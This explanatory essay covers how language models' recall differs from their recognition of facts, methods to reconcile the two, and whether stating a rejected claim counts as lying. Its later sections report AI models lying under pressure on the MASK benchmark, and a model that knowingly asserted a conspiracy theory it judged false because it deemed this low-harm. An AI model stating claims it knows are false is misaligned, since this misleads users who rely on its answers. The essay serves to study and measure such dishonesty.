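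Competition between answers could explain why learning one fact harms recall of another. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of facts the models already knew and facts they didn't. As the models learned the new facts, their accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 points. Accuracy stayed stable when the training used only known facts in the same question format, so a change in answer style can't explain the drop. Penalizing the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself reduced the drop to about 2 points.

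The harm depended on how much the new names resembled real ones. Learning the countries of a million invented places with names like "Bergadena" lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning those of a million places named with random codes lowered it by at most 4. Kaplan and colleagues' explanation is that the model represents Bergadena much as it represents Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also strengthens "Greece" as the answer for Milan. The model forgets Milan's country when "Greece" becomes a stronger answer than "Italy".

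This suggests why a model might still verify a fact after it stops generating it. Suppose the score for "Italy" stays at 10 while "Greece" rises from 8 to 11. The open answer changes to "Greece". If the model accepts any answer that scores at least 9, it will still accept that Milan is in Italy, but it will now also accept that Milan is in Greece. Kaplan and colleagues tested only open answers, so whether their models behave this way is unknown.

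Competition can also explain the result after an update, when the model gives the new answer to the open question but the old answer remains strong enough for the model to accept it. There is separate evidence that old answers can survive a change. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (*The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, 2026) edited models' weights to replace facts, then found an input prefix that restored the original answer for 80% of the edited facts not used to find the prefix.

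Davidson and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the old answer survives because the training data contains no statement that it is false. Text about a new chief executive often doesn't mention the previous one. But labeling the old answer as false may not be enough. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that labeled a claim as false, and the models came to treat the claim as true. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100-meter gold medal. According to a news report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the models still affirmed the false claims 39.9% of the time on average when the documents also gave specific corrections, such as the name of the real winner.

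These models learned the false claim and its denial together, whereas an update comes after the model has learned the old fact. A direct test would repeat the update experiment, but also train some models on sentences saying that the old answer is no longer correct, and others to reply "false" when asked about it. If only the second kind of training worked, models would need training in judging the old answer false as well as the information that the answer had changed.

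## Using a model's judgments to improve its answers

If a model recognizes a fact that it fails to recall, its judgments may be enough to correct the answer. The simplest method is to sample several answers, have the model score each one, and keep the highest-scoring one. This requires no training or answer key, but it works only if the right answer is among the samples and the model scores it above the wrong answers it tends to give.

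### How much selection can gain

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" 50% of the time, "Canberra" 35% and "Melbourne" 15%. The same model then acts as the judge, and it always ranks the three cities in the same order. If it ranks Canberra first, the final answer is right whenever "Canberra" appears among the *n* samples, which has a probability of 1 − 0.65ⁿ. If it ranks Sydney first and Canberra second, the final answer is right only when "Canberra" appears and "Sydney" doesn't, which has a probability of 0.5ⁿ − 0.15ⁿ. The last column averages over many such questions, with the judge ranking the right answer first on 80% of them:

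| Samples | Judge ranks Canberra first | Judge ranks Sydney first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 58% | 23% | 51% |
| 4 | 82% | 6% | 67% |
| 8 | 97% | 0.4% | 78% |
| 32 | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Drawing more samples brings average accuracy closer to the judge's accuracy, but it makes results worse on questions where the judge scores the model's most common wrong answer above the right one. Greedy decoding would get all of these questions wrong, so even a mediocre judge helps. On questions that greedy decoding gets right, the same judge can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

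The judge also can't choose an answer that isn't among the samples. If "Canberra" had a probability of 0.1%, eight samples would include it less than 1% of the time.

Gekhman and colleagues ran into both limits when they used their trained classifier to choose among 1,000 sampled answers. Greedy decoding got about 21% of the questions right, and the classifier improved on that by a relative 12%, or two to three percentage points. At least one sample was right for 44% of the questions, so the classifier chose a right answer in only a little over half of those cases. Accuracy would have risen by a further 40% in relative terms if the models had generated the right answers that the classifier would have ranked first. The classifier had learned from 2,000 labeled questions, so a model that judges its answers without such training would probably gain less.

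### Why factual questions showed almost no gain

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured what models gain from judging their own answers. They drew 128 answers per question, had the same model score each answer, and kept the fifth with the highest scores. Their gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. These are the results for Qwen-2 models on 3,610 factual questions from Natural Questions, with the gap on grade-school mathematics for comparison:

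| Model size | Accuracy on factual questions | Gap in points, factual questions | Gap in points, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 6.5% | −0.1 | 3.4 |
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 | 2.4 |

The factual result also held for older Qwen models and for Llama-2. Across 14 models and two filtering rules, the largest gain was 0.8 points and the largest loss was 2.3. Song and colleagues suggest that stating a fact and checking it both depend on whether the model has learned the fact, so checking adds little.

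The accuracies in the table don't fit another possible explanation, that the models had already mastered these facts and the gap had closed, as Davidson and colleagues found it usually does with enough exposure. Song and colleagues counted only listed answers as correct, which lowers the scores somewhat, but a model that scores 29% or 41% still has many errors to fix.

A better explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Davidson and colleagues supplied the true answer for every fact. GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of the true basketball scores from around 2013 but could state only 50%, so for at least 30% of the games it accepted a score it had not produced. Selecting from a model's own sampled answers can't use that ability unless the exact score is among them. Davidson and colleagues also made up their wrong answers, while the judge in Song and colleagues' study was given the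 model's own errors, which a model is especially likely to accept.

Song and colleagues also compared answers within each question. If all 128 answers to a question are "Sydney", keeping the highest-scoring fifth changes nothing, even if the judge gives them all low scores. A judge could therefore be good at detecting which questions the model got wrong, and so when it should abstain, but still have a gap of zero.

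Some details of the test may have reduced the gap further. The models had no chat training, and they judged answers to the factual questions without reasoning first. The sampling settings also excluded the least likely tokens, which removes some rare correct answers. The result is good evidence that these models gained almost nothing from this method on factual questions, but a current model that reasons before judging might do better.

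### An early attempt to combine the two scores

A year earlier, Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) tried to reconcile a model's answers with its judgments without retraining it. In *The Consensus Game*, they treated the generator and the discriminator (their term for the validator) as players in a game. A random draw determines whether the generator should give a correct or an incorrect answer, and the generator picks one from a fixed list. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses whether the draw called for a correct or an incorrect one. Both players score a point if the guess is right.

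The players can score perfectly while agreeing on a falsehood. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the generator can offer "Nairobi" as the correct answer and "Honolulu" as the incorrect one, as long as the discriminator follows the same convention. To prevent this, Jacob and colleagues penalized both players for moving away from the model's original probabilities. After many rounds, the generator's new probability for a correct answer is roughly proportional to

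original probability × exp(agreement / 2λ)

Here *agreement* is the average probability that the discriminator calls the answer correct, and λ is the strength of the penalty, set to 0.1. At this value, an answer that the discriminator always calls correct gains a factor of about 150 over one that it never calls correct.

On the harder ARC science questions, LLaMA-7B chose the correct answer 47.3% of the time using its generator probabilities, 42.7% using its discriminator scores and 58.7% using the consensus game. Most of that gain came from comparing each option's probability when the prompt asked for a correct answer with its probability when the prompt asked for an incorrect one, which raised accuracy to 56.5% without the game.

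These questions were multiple-choice, so the right answer was always among the options. On TruthfulQA, which asks open factual questions, the method had to choose among ten sampled answers. LLaMA-7B improved only from 33.4% to 34.6%. LLaMA-13B improved from 33.1% to 39.8%, but using its discriminator scores alone gave 39.1%.

### Training on answers the model agrees with

Selection costs extra computation for every question. Fine-tuning can avoid that cost if it builds the improvement into the model's weights. The *consistency fine-tuning* of Li and colleagues uses no labeled answers and has four steps:

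1. The model takes their consistency test, which for trivia means writing a correct and a misleading answer and then choosing between them.
2. The researchers keep only the consistent pairs of answers and choices.
3. They fine-tune the model to reproduce both the answers and the choices in the pairs they kept.
4. The tuned model produces a new set of pairs, more of which are consistent, and the researchers train the original model again on those.

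Li and colleagues report that this raised the average consistency of Alpaca-30B from 60% to 93%. This comparison slightly overstates the gain, because the 60% average includes two arithmetic tasks prompted without step-by-step reasoning. When those tasks used reasoning throughout, the average rose from 65% to 93% after two rounds and 94% after three.

On trivia, most of the improvement was in agreement:

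| Alpaca-30B on trivia | Consistency | Correct open answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.9% | 66.3% | 65.4% |
| Trained on all pairs, without filtering | 74.8% | 68.4% | 66.5% |
| Consistency fine-tuning, one round | 92.8% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Consistency fine-tuning, three rounds | 96.4% | 67.5% | 69.6% |

Consistency rose by 16.5 points and recall by 1.2. Training on all the pairs, consistent or not, raised recall slightly more, probably because the filter removed few errors. Li and colleagues found that consistent answers were right about 10 points more often than inconsistent ones. But 80% of the pairs were consistent before filtering, so the filtered answers would be only about 2 points more accurate than the full set.

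If 96.4% of the pairs are consistent and only 67.5% of the answers are right, at least 29% of the pairs must be consistent but have a wrong answer. Before training, the minimum was 14%. Both minimums are probably somewhat too high, because exact-match scoring counts some valid answers as wrong.

The method helped more on tasks other than recall. The score for writing in line with an assigned persona doubled from 42% to 84%. But on an arithmetic puzzle, consistency rose from 82% to 97% between the first and third rounds, while the share of right answers fell from 63% to 48%.

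### Training the validator to follow the generator

*RankAlign*, by Rodriguez and colleagues, changes the model's judgments to match the order of its generator scores. Training takes two question-answer pairs, such as "Canberra" for Australia and "Toronto" for Canada. If the generator gives "Canberra" a clearly higher probability, the validator should also be more likely to say "yes" to it. The loss is

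loss = −log σ(β [log P(Yes | higher pair) − log P(Yes | lower pair)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss reacts to a difference. Suppose β is 1 and the validator's probability of "yes" is 0.4 for the higher pair and 0.8 for the lower one. The loss is then 1.10. If training swaps the two probabilities, it falls to 0.41.

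The loss doesn't depend on which answers are true. If the generator prefers Sydney to Canberra, training on those two answers would make the validator prefer Sydney too.

RankAlign raised the correlation between generator and validator scores by an average of 31.8 points on a 100-point scale, which is 0.318 on the usual scale. For Gemma-2-2B, the gain sometimes came at a high cost:

| Task | Correlation before | Correlation after | Generator accuracy before | Generator accuracy after |
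|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category membership | 0.76 | 0.94 | 83.7% | 83.8% |
| Synonyms in context | 0.58 | 0.77 | 77.7% | 51.1% |
| Trivia, right answers only | 0.19 | 0.57 | 88.6% | 44.5% |

Generator accuracy here measures whether the first token of a right answer is among the model's 100 most likely tokens and the first token of a wrong answer isn't. This is a lenient test, so a drop to 44.5% on trivia is severe. The validator also got worse at trivia, accepting 40% of right answers, down from 64%.

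The generator can change even though the loss applies only to the judgments, because both use the same weights. If training lowers the generator log-odds of every candidate by the same amount, the model may no longer output any of them, even though the correlation stays the same. This may have happened on the synonym task, where both right and wrong synonyms ended up far down the model's list of likely tokens.

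Rodriguez and colleagues call the loss of accuracy mild. That is fair for category membership, and they report little effect on trivia generation in the Llama models, but it doesn't describe Gemma's results on trivia. They also trained the generator to follow the validator, which raised the correlation less. This training increased generator accuracy to 90.2% on category membership but lowered it to 71.6% on trivia.

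### Training the generator to follow the validator

In July 2026, largely the same team returned to that direction with a method called FLORA. Rodriguez and colleagues take two answers to the same question and train the generator to prefer the one that the validator scores higher:

loss = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the generator's score for the answer that the validator ranks higher, and s⁻ is its score for the answer ranked lower. Both scores are adjusted for how common each answer is, because otherwise training could penalize a right answer for being rare.

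Unlike consistency fine-tuning and RankAlign, FLORA uses labels. It trains the model on answers known to be right and on correct judgments, and discards pairs in which the validator's preference contradicts a label. Some of its gain therefore comes from ordinary supervised training, which Rodriguez and colleagues tested separately. On programming problems, the AUROC of Gemma-4-31B's generator scores for separating right from wrong solutions was 0.73 before training, 0.85 after supervised training and 0.94 after FLORA. The scores' correlation with the validator rose from 0.22 to 0.76. Validator accuracy held steady or improved.

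The advantage was smaller on naming members of a category, the task closest to factual recall. Gemma-2-9B's AUROC on this task rose from 0.81 to 0.93, compared with 0.88 for supervised training and 0.92 for RankAlign. The choice of frequency correction can also matter a lot. On instruction following, the same model improved from 0.78 to 0.85 with one correction and fell to 0.61 with the other, although the second may have been at a disadvantage because both versions were scored with the first.

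Rodriguez and colleagues did not test FLORA on open factual questions or show that it improves greedy answers. For example, training might raise Canberra above Perth and Melbourne but leave it below Sydney. The AUROC would improve, but the model would still answer "Sydney".

### Detecting agreement without truth

A model that generates "Sydney" and then rejects it can become consistent by generating "Canberra" or by accepting "Sydney", and both changes raise its consistency score equally. In the earlier example of 100 answers, training the model to accept everything would raise its consistency from 80% to 100%. It would still give 60 right answers, and it would no longer catch the 15 errors it used to reject.

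Four measures on facts held back from training can reveal such problems:

| Measure | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Greedy answers to open questions, graded against a key | Agreement rises but recall doesn't |
| Share of its own wrong answers that the model accepts | The model has learned to approve its errors |
| Share of questions with a right answer somewhere in many samples | Training has made rare right answers even rarer |
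| The same scores after training on unfiltered answers | The gain comes from format or extra practice, not from the judgments |

Song and colleagues found that Qwen-1.5 models lost rare right answers when trained repeatedly on mathematics solutions that the models themselves had approved. The gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds. A single try was more likely to be right than before, but a large set of tries was less likely to include a right answer. The same loss occurred when a larger model judged the solutions, but not when the researchers filtered them using the true answers, probably because training reinforces any wrong answer the judge approves. Two of the models also improved by more than the filtering could explain, because they had learned to put their answers in the required format.

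### Deciding what to do

These steps assume that a developer has several hundred test questions of the kind that users ask, with known answers:

1. Record the greedy answer, a few dozen samples and the judge's choice for each question.
2. To decide which side to trust, look only at questions where the judge's choice differs from the greedy answer. Suppose they differ on 120 of 1,000 questions, and the judge is right on 50, the greedy answer on 30 and neither on 40. Using the judge gains 20 questions, or 2 points. McNemar's statistic is 20²/80 = 5, so this is probably not chance. If the greedy answer wins, leave it alone.
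3. Look the fact up if the right answer rarely appears among the samples, or if it changes over time. A model may accept both the old and the new answer after an update, so its approval doesn't show that an answer is current.
4. Retrain if the facts are stable, the errors are common and labeled answers are available. Train the weaker side toward the stronger one, and stop when recall on held-out facts stops rising, even if consistency is still going up.
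5. Abstain if looking the fact up isn't possible and the chance of a right answer is too low for the purpose.

A stronger model can serve as the judge. Song and colleagues found that, on mathematics, the gain from judging grew with the judge's capability and shrank as the generator improved, since a better generator's errors are harder to detect. But the two models may share errors. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were both wrong about the same stock-market values more than twice as often as expected by chance.

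A model still needs judgment when it looks facts up. Davidson and colleagues note that it must choose among the answers it retrieves, and that language models write more and more of the source material. They did not test looking facts up as a remedy.

The threshold for abstaining depends on how much harm an error does. If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right answer does good, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). When *c* is 3, the threshold is 75%.

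If GPT 5.4 judged its own answers about basketball scores as it judged scores proposed to it, it would accept 80% of the right ones and 12% of the wrong ones. If it gave only the answers it accepted, it would answer 46% of the questions and be right on 87% of those. But models accept their own errors more readily. If this multiplied GPT 5.4's odds of accepting a wrong answer by 2.3 to 8.5, the range of odds ratios in the study of medical images, it would be right on only 60% to 77% of the questions it answered, which might not meet the 75% threshold. The developer therefore has to measure how often the model accepts its own errors.

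The option to abstain is most important for small models, because they can't store every fact users may ask about. Models should be able to abstain when judging a proposed answer as well as when answering an open question, since GPT 5.4 nano often declined open questions but never declined to judge a proposed value.

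## Deciding whether stating a rejected claim is dishonest

A student asks a model who wrote *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall*, and the model answers "Charlotte Brontë". In a new conversation, the student asks whether Charlotte Brontë wrote it, and the model answers "No". The second answer is correct, because her sister Anne wrote it. So the model made a mistake that checking its first answer this way would have caught. Whether the mistake was dishonest depends on what counts as a lie and on what the model believed, if it believed anything.

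### Lying, honesty and truthfulness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. Someone who passes on a false rumor in good faith therefore doesn't lie. The definition also covers some true statements. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he thinks the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied.

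Some philosophers don't think lying requires an intention to deceive. A witness who gives false testimony out of fear of a violent defendant may not want anyone to believe it, but still seems to be lying. Others don't think the speaker has to believe the statement is false. Thomas Carson requires only that the speaker doesn't believe it is true, or thinks it is probably false. Seana Shiffrin holds that people also lie if they have no opinion on a claim but assert it without qualification.

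*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, treats honesty and truthfulness as separate standards. Roughly, a truthful system avoids stating falsehoods, and an honest one avoids stating what it doesn't believe. If a model has learned the wrong author for a book and names that author, it is being honest but not truthful. An examiner can test truthfulness with an answer key, but testing honesty requires a way to find out what the model believes.

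### Which answer expresses the model's belief

The simplest view is that the model's verdict expresses its belief. The student's second question is directly about whether the claim is true, and for many facts a model's verdicts are more accurate than its open answers. On this view, the model's first answer was dishonest because the model believed it was false. But it wouldn't be a lie in the traditional sense unless the model also intended to mislead the student, and two conflicting answers aren't evidence of that intent.

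Accuracy is a weak reason to treat the model's verdict as its belief, because people's real beliefs are often wrong. If the model's open answer expressed its belief instead, the "No" would be the dishonest answer. Verdicts can also depend on the wording of the question or on a bias toward "yes" or "no".

The two answers may not conflict. Suppose a model gives Charlotte a 40% chance of being the author, Anne 35% and their sister Emily 25%. Charlotte is its best guess, but "No" is also the right verdict on that guess, because it is 60% likely to be wrong. The first answer was at fault only for expressing no doubt, and it would not have been at fault if the student had asked for a best guess. Recall tests that ask for a best guess are therefore poor evidence of dishonesty.

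#### Requiring a stable belief

A stricter view is that a single answer or verdict isn't enough to establish a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives what it calls the easiest argument that models have beliefs: they seem to know things, such as the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. That argument works best when a model's responses agree, and it doesn't help with a model that names Charlotte and then rejects her.

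Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for counting something inside a model as a representation of belief. Applied to the novel, they would require roughly the following:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is usually right about authors that the model has had a good chance to learn |
| Coherence | It doesn't support both "Charlotte wrote it" and "Anne wrote it" |
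| Uniformity | The same kind of representation works for other topics, such as capitals |
| Use | It affects what the model writes |

These criteria apply to a model's internal states, such as the activations that a trained classifier reads. An examiner who can't see those states can still test the model's behavior by rewording the question or asking the model to sort the Brontë sisters' novels onto three shelves, one per sister. If the model rejects Charlotte as the author in every wording but puts the novel on her shelf, the rejection is not guiding its behavior.

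On this view, the model in the example may have no belief about who wrote the novel, in which case it can't have lied. But people with muddled opinions can still lie, and the view would let a developer make a model count as more honest by making its answers less consistent.

#### Information available for one task and not another

*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) describes a man named Jack who rarely sees his neighbor Beatrice Ogden. Asked for the name of the person in apartment 23-H, Jack can't answer. Asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. If we say Jack believes that the person in 23-H is named Beatrice Ogden, he should be able to answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, he should be able to answer neither.

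Elga and Rayo conclude that a description of what someone believes must also specify when the information is available. They do this with an *access table*, which lists the information a person can use in each situation. They also count false information as information, so a table can describe a model that gives a wrong name where Jack gives none:

| Question | Information available |
|---|---|
| Who wrote *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall*? | Charlotte Brontë wrote it |
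| Did Charlotte Brontë write it? | Charlotte Brontë did not write it |

The model then made an error without lying, because the information that would have corrected it was not available when it answered. People have similar trouble with another of Elga and Rayo's examples, which asks for an English word ending in "mt". Someone who can't think of one may still feel they already knew it when they hear "dreamt".

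This view could excuse too much. If a model tells customers that a dangerous product is safe but tells everyone else the truth, a defender could add a row to the table for customers' questions and claim that the truth isn't available in that situation. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that a table with very specific situations may only list behaviors without explaining them, and they want the situations to be broad enough to reveal a pattern. If a model fails to name many authors but rejects wrong ones no matter who asks, that pattern supports the access explanation. If its answer changes only when the truth would lose a sale, a difference in goals is the more likely explanation.

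#### Indifference and unwarranted confidence

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying, which misrepresents the facts or the speaker's own beliefs, from *bullshit*, in which the speaker doesn't care whether a statement is true and misrepresents what they are trying to do. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that false output from language models is bullshit, rather than lying or hallucination, because the models are designed to produce plausible text without any concern for truth. They distinguish two senses of the term and argue that models clearly fit at least one.

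One reply is that many models are not completely insensitive to truth. In Davidson and colleagues' study, for example, GPT 5.4 could usually tell true basketball scores from false ones. Hicks and colleagues could answer that this strengthens the charge, since a system that can tell true from false but doesn't use that ability when answering is a better example of indifference than a system without the ability.

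A second reply is that developers now train models for honesty, which complicates the claim about what models are designed to do. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that such training reduced deception. But a model trained to give fewer false answers may still be indifferent to truth in Frankfurt's sense.

The concept of bullshit is also too broad to separate one answer from another. Bullshit can be true, so "Anne Brontë" might deserve the label as much as "Charlotte Brontë". A more useful question is whether the model expressed more confidence than its own judgments support. An examiner can measure that without a theory of what models care about.

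### How MASK separates lies from errors

MASK, a test from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, looks for cases in which a model contradicts its own belief under pressure. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, wrote it because many tests described as measuring honesty really measure accuracy, so a model that knows more looks more honest. MASK has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. For most of them, the procedure is as follows:

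1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to make a false claim, for instance while writing a press statement.
2. In separate conversations without that pressure, the model answers a direct question about the same claim three times. For yes/no claims, it also answers two related questions.
3. Another model extracts the position taken in each response.
4. If the belief answers are consistent and the pressured statement contradicts them, the statement counts as a lie.

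If the belief answers are inconsistent, MASK records "no belief" and doesn't count a lie. It also doesn't count evasive statements as lies. The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, so a model can raise its score by evading or by having no consistent belief. The effect is large for small models:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Honesty score | Accurate beliefs |
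|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 23.0% |

Ren and colleagues report that models trained with more computation were less honest. This relationship weakened but did not disappear when they left out the examples in which a model had no belief. Llama 3.2 1B has the best honesty score of any model in the study, although it made an honest statement in only 14% of the examples. Comparisons of models should therefore include the share of honest statements as well as the share of lies.

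When Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its replies agreed with MASK's labels for 83.6% of the statements MASK had classed as honest or as lies. About two thirds of these statements were lies, so a model that always confessed to lying would have agreed about 67% of the time. The result supports the labels, but a confession is also a judgment about a claim, much like the answers MASK uses to establish belief.

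#### A gap that looks like a lie

The recognition-recall gap could make MASK count an error as a lie. Suppose the pressured prompt asks for an advertisement for a set of Charlotte Brontë's novels, and the belief questions ask whether she wrote *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall*. A model might name Charlotte as the author whenever it writes about the novel, with or without pressure, but consistently answer "No" to the belief questions. MASK would then record a lie even though the pressure did not change what the model wrote.

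MASK lacks a control that sets the same writing task without the incentive. This problem probably affects few of its results, because many of the claims it tests are easy to get right, such as whether a zoo has living woolly mammoths. It would matter much more in a test of obscure facts. It can't affect examples that state the relevant facts in the prompt, which make up 27% of the private test set, according to Scale Labs' *MASK*.

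MASK also doesn't test whether a model intends to deceive. Ren and colleagues include intent in their definition of lying, but they build it into the scenarios by choosing situations in which the statement could plausibly mislead someone. MASK can miss lies because it checks only one claim per example, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that models often lie about something else in the same response. According to the paper, this matters less when researchers only want to compare how often different models lie.

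#### Later results

Many newer models score much higher, but scores still differ widely between developers. Scale Labs lists honesty scores on the private test set of 72.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 95.3% for the later Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of figures from Anthropic, reports 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but only about 45% for Code World Model.

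Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When a system prompt steered it toward a conspiracy theory, such as a faked moon landing, it recognized in its written reasoning that the claim was false but made the claim anyway, partly because it judged the response to be "low-harm". A failure of recall can't explain this, because the correct information was in the model's reasoning before it answered.

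Whether such a response is a lie depends partly on whether it is role-play. An actor who speaks a false line on stage doesn't lie, because the audience isn't meant to believe it. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a modified version of MASK that doesn't count a response as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. On this version, the dishonesty rates are 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6, but the change means they can't be compared with ordinary MASK results. Excluding role-play is reasonable, but the reader must also be able to recognize it, because a user who can't see the system prompt may take the conspiracy theory for the model's real answer.

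### Four cases and how to test them

The views of belief agree about some cases and disagree about others:

| Case | The verdict is the belief | A belief must be stable | Access depends on the task | Unwarranted confidence is the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single error without any incentive | Dishonest, though without evidence of intent | Not a lie if there is no stable belief | An error | At fault if the answer leaves out doubt |
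| An error repeated after the model rejected it | Dishonest | Dishonest if the rejection is stable | Hard to excuse, because the rejection is in the conversation | At fault for ignoring the check |
| A false claim made only under an incentive | Dishonest | Dishonest if the belief is stable without the incentive | Dishonest if only the incentive changes the answer | At fault, and possibly lying |
| A confident claim despite doubt | Dishonest if the verdict is "false" | Often no settled belief | An error if the doubt wasn't available | At fault |

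#### A single error

For the student's question about the novel, the examiner should repeat both questions in new conversations, with several wordings, and allow "I don't know". If the model usually says "Anne", the first answer was probably an unlucky sample. If it nearly always says "Charlotte" but also nearly always rejects her as the author, the access explanation fits better, especially if the same thing happens with other books. Having the model sort the novels onto shelves can show which response agrees with its other behavior.

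Neither result makes the answer a lie in the traditional sense, because nothing in the question gave the model a reason to mislead the student, and the false answer didn't depend on what the student would come to believe. "The model stated a claim it rejects when asked" describes this accurately without implying a motive.

#### An error repeated after a check

Now suppose the student asks for an essay. The model names Charlotte as the author in its draft, checks the draft and concludes that this is wrong, then names Charlotte again in the final essay. The correction is in the conversation, so the model no longer has to retrieve it from its weights.

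The model may still not have been dishonest. It may have copied the name from its draft, as may also have happened in Dhuliawala and colleagues' list-writing experiment when one prompt contained both the draft and the checks. Or it may have rejected Charlotte but been unable to recall Anne, and then used the only name it had.

The examiner can test both. Deleting the draft but keeping the check's conclusion shows whether copying caused the error. Telling the model to leave out the author if it isn't sure removes the need for a name. The examiner should also ask the model for the check's conclusion, to confirm that it can use that part of the conversation. If the model reports the conclusion correctly and still names Charlotte after these changes, the essay is much harder to excuse as an error. To show intent, the examiner would still need to find a reason for the model to prefer Charlotte,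 such as a request in the prompt or a motive in its reasoning.

The check must be neutral, because if a model rejected the name only under pressure, stating the name again doesn't contradict a stable belief.

#### A false claim under an incentive

Suppose a bookseller's system prompt tells the model to sell a set of Charlotte Brontë's novels, and a customer asks who wrote *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall*. The examiner should ask the same question in four conditions:

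| Incentive | Answer if the model misremembers | Answer if the incentive decides |
|---|---|---|
| None | Charlotte | Anne |
| Sell Charlotte's novels | Charlotte | Charlotte |
| Sell Anne's novels | Charlotte | Anne |
| Sell Emily's novels | Charlotte | Emily |

Asking the same question each time rules out a difference between recall and recognition. The prompt must not present the false claim as new evidence, because the model might then change its belief rather than contradict it. Ren and colleagues avoid such prompts for this reason. Mentioning Charlotte could also make the model more likely to give her name, so another condition should mention her novels without asking the model to sell them.

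A change in the answer shows that the incentive affects it, but not that the model intended to deceive the customer. To test for something like intent, the examiner can vary what the customer already knows. If the model names Charlotte to an uninformed customer but not to one who has just mentioned studying Anne's novels, it is making the false claim only when the customer could believe it. Reasoning in which the model recognizes the claim as false and then plans to persuade the customer would be more direct evidence.

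Running each prompt only once can understate how many prompts lead a model to lie. Ren and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples when they ran each pressure prompt once, and lied at least once in 42.1% of examples when they ran each prompt ten times.

This is the clearest of the four cases. If a model reliably gives the right answer without the incentive and a false one with it, the false answer is a fault under all four views. The remaining dispute is whether to call it a lie when the model may not have intentions in the human sense, though the effect on the customer is the same either way.

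#### A confident claim despite doubt

In the last case, the model states flatly that Charlotte Brontë wrote the novel, but when asked how likely this is, it gives a probability of 40%. This probably isn't a lie under the traditional definition, because being unsure of a claim is different from believing it false. It could be a lie under Carson's and Shiffrin's broader definitions, since the model asserted without qualification something it rated more likely false than true.

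The model's reported doubt can support a charge of dishonesty only if it is well calibrated. If about 40% of the answers the model rates as 40% likely to be right are right, it had useful information about its own errors, and its answers didn't include it. If 90% of them are right, the confident answers were reasonable and the reported doubt was misleading.

The examiner can then ask the open questions again and invite the model to express uncertainty. If the doubt now appears in the answers, the original wording or the model's training probably suppressed it. If it still appears only in reply to a separate question, the access explanation is more plausible. Users get the same overconfident answer in both cases, but a change in instructions may fix the first problem, while the second requires a separate check or more training.

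Developers can encourage this behavior by how they score answers. Anthropic reports results on a factual test that adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining. Under that rule, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the model expresses doubt and how much harm its errors do.

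### Whether developers have a duty to add checking

A developer can have a duty to prevent false answers even if the model never lies. *Truthful AI* discusses *negligent falsehoods*, which are roughly false statements that an AI system should have been able to recognize as likely false. If a model reliably rejects its own claim when asked, that is good evidence that it could have recognized the error. Judging whether a falsehood is negligent, unlike judging whether it is a lie, doesn't require deciding which response expresses a belief.

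The main argument against a general duty is that checking also removes right answers. For 100 basketball scores, the worst case considered earlier, in which GPT 5.4 accepts its own errors especially readily, gives these results:

| | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a check | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| With a check | 40 | 27 | 33 |

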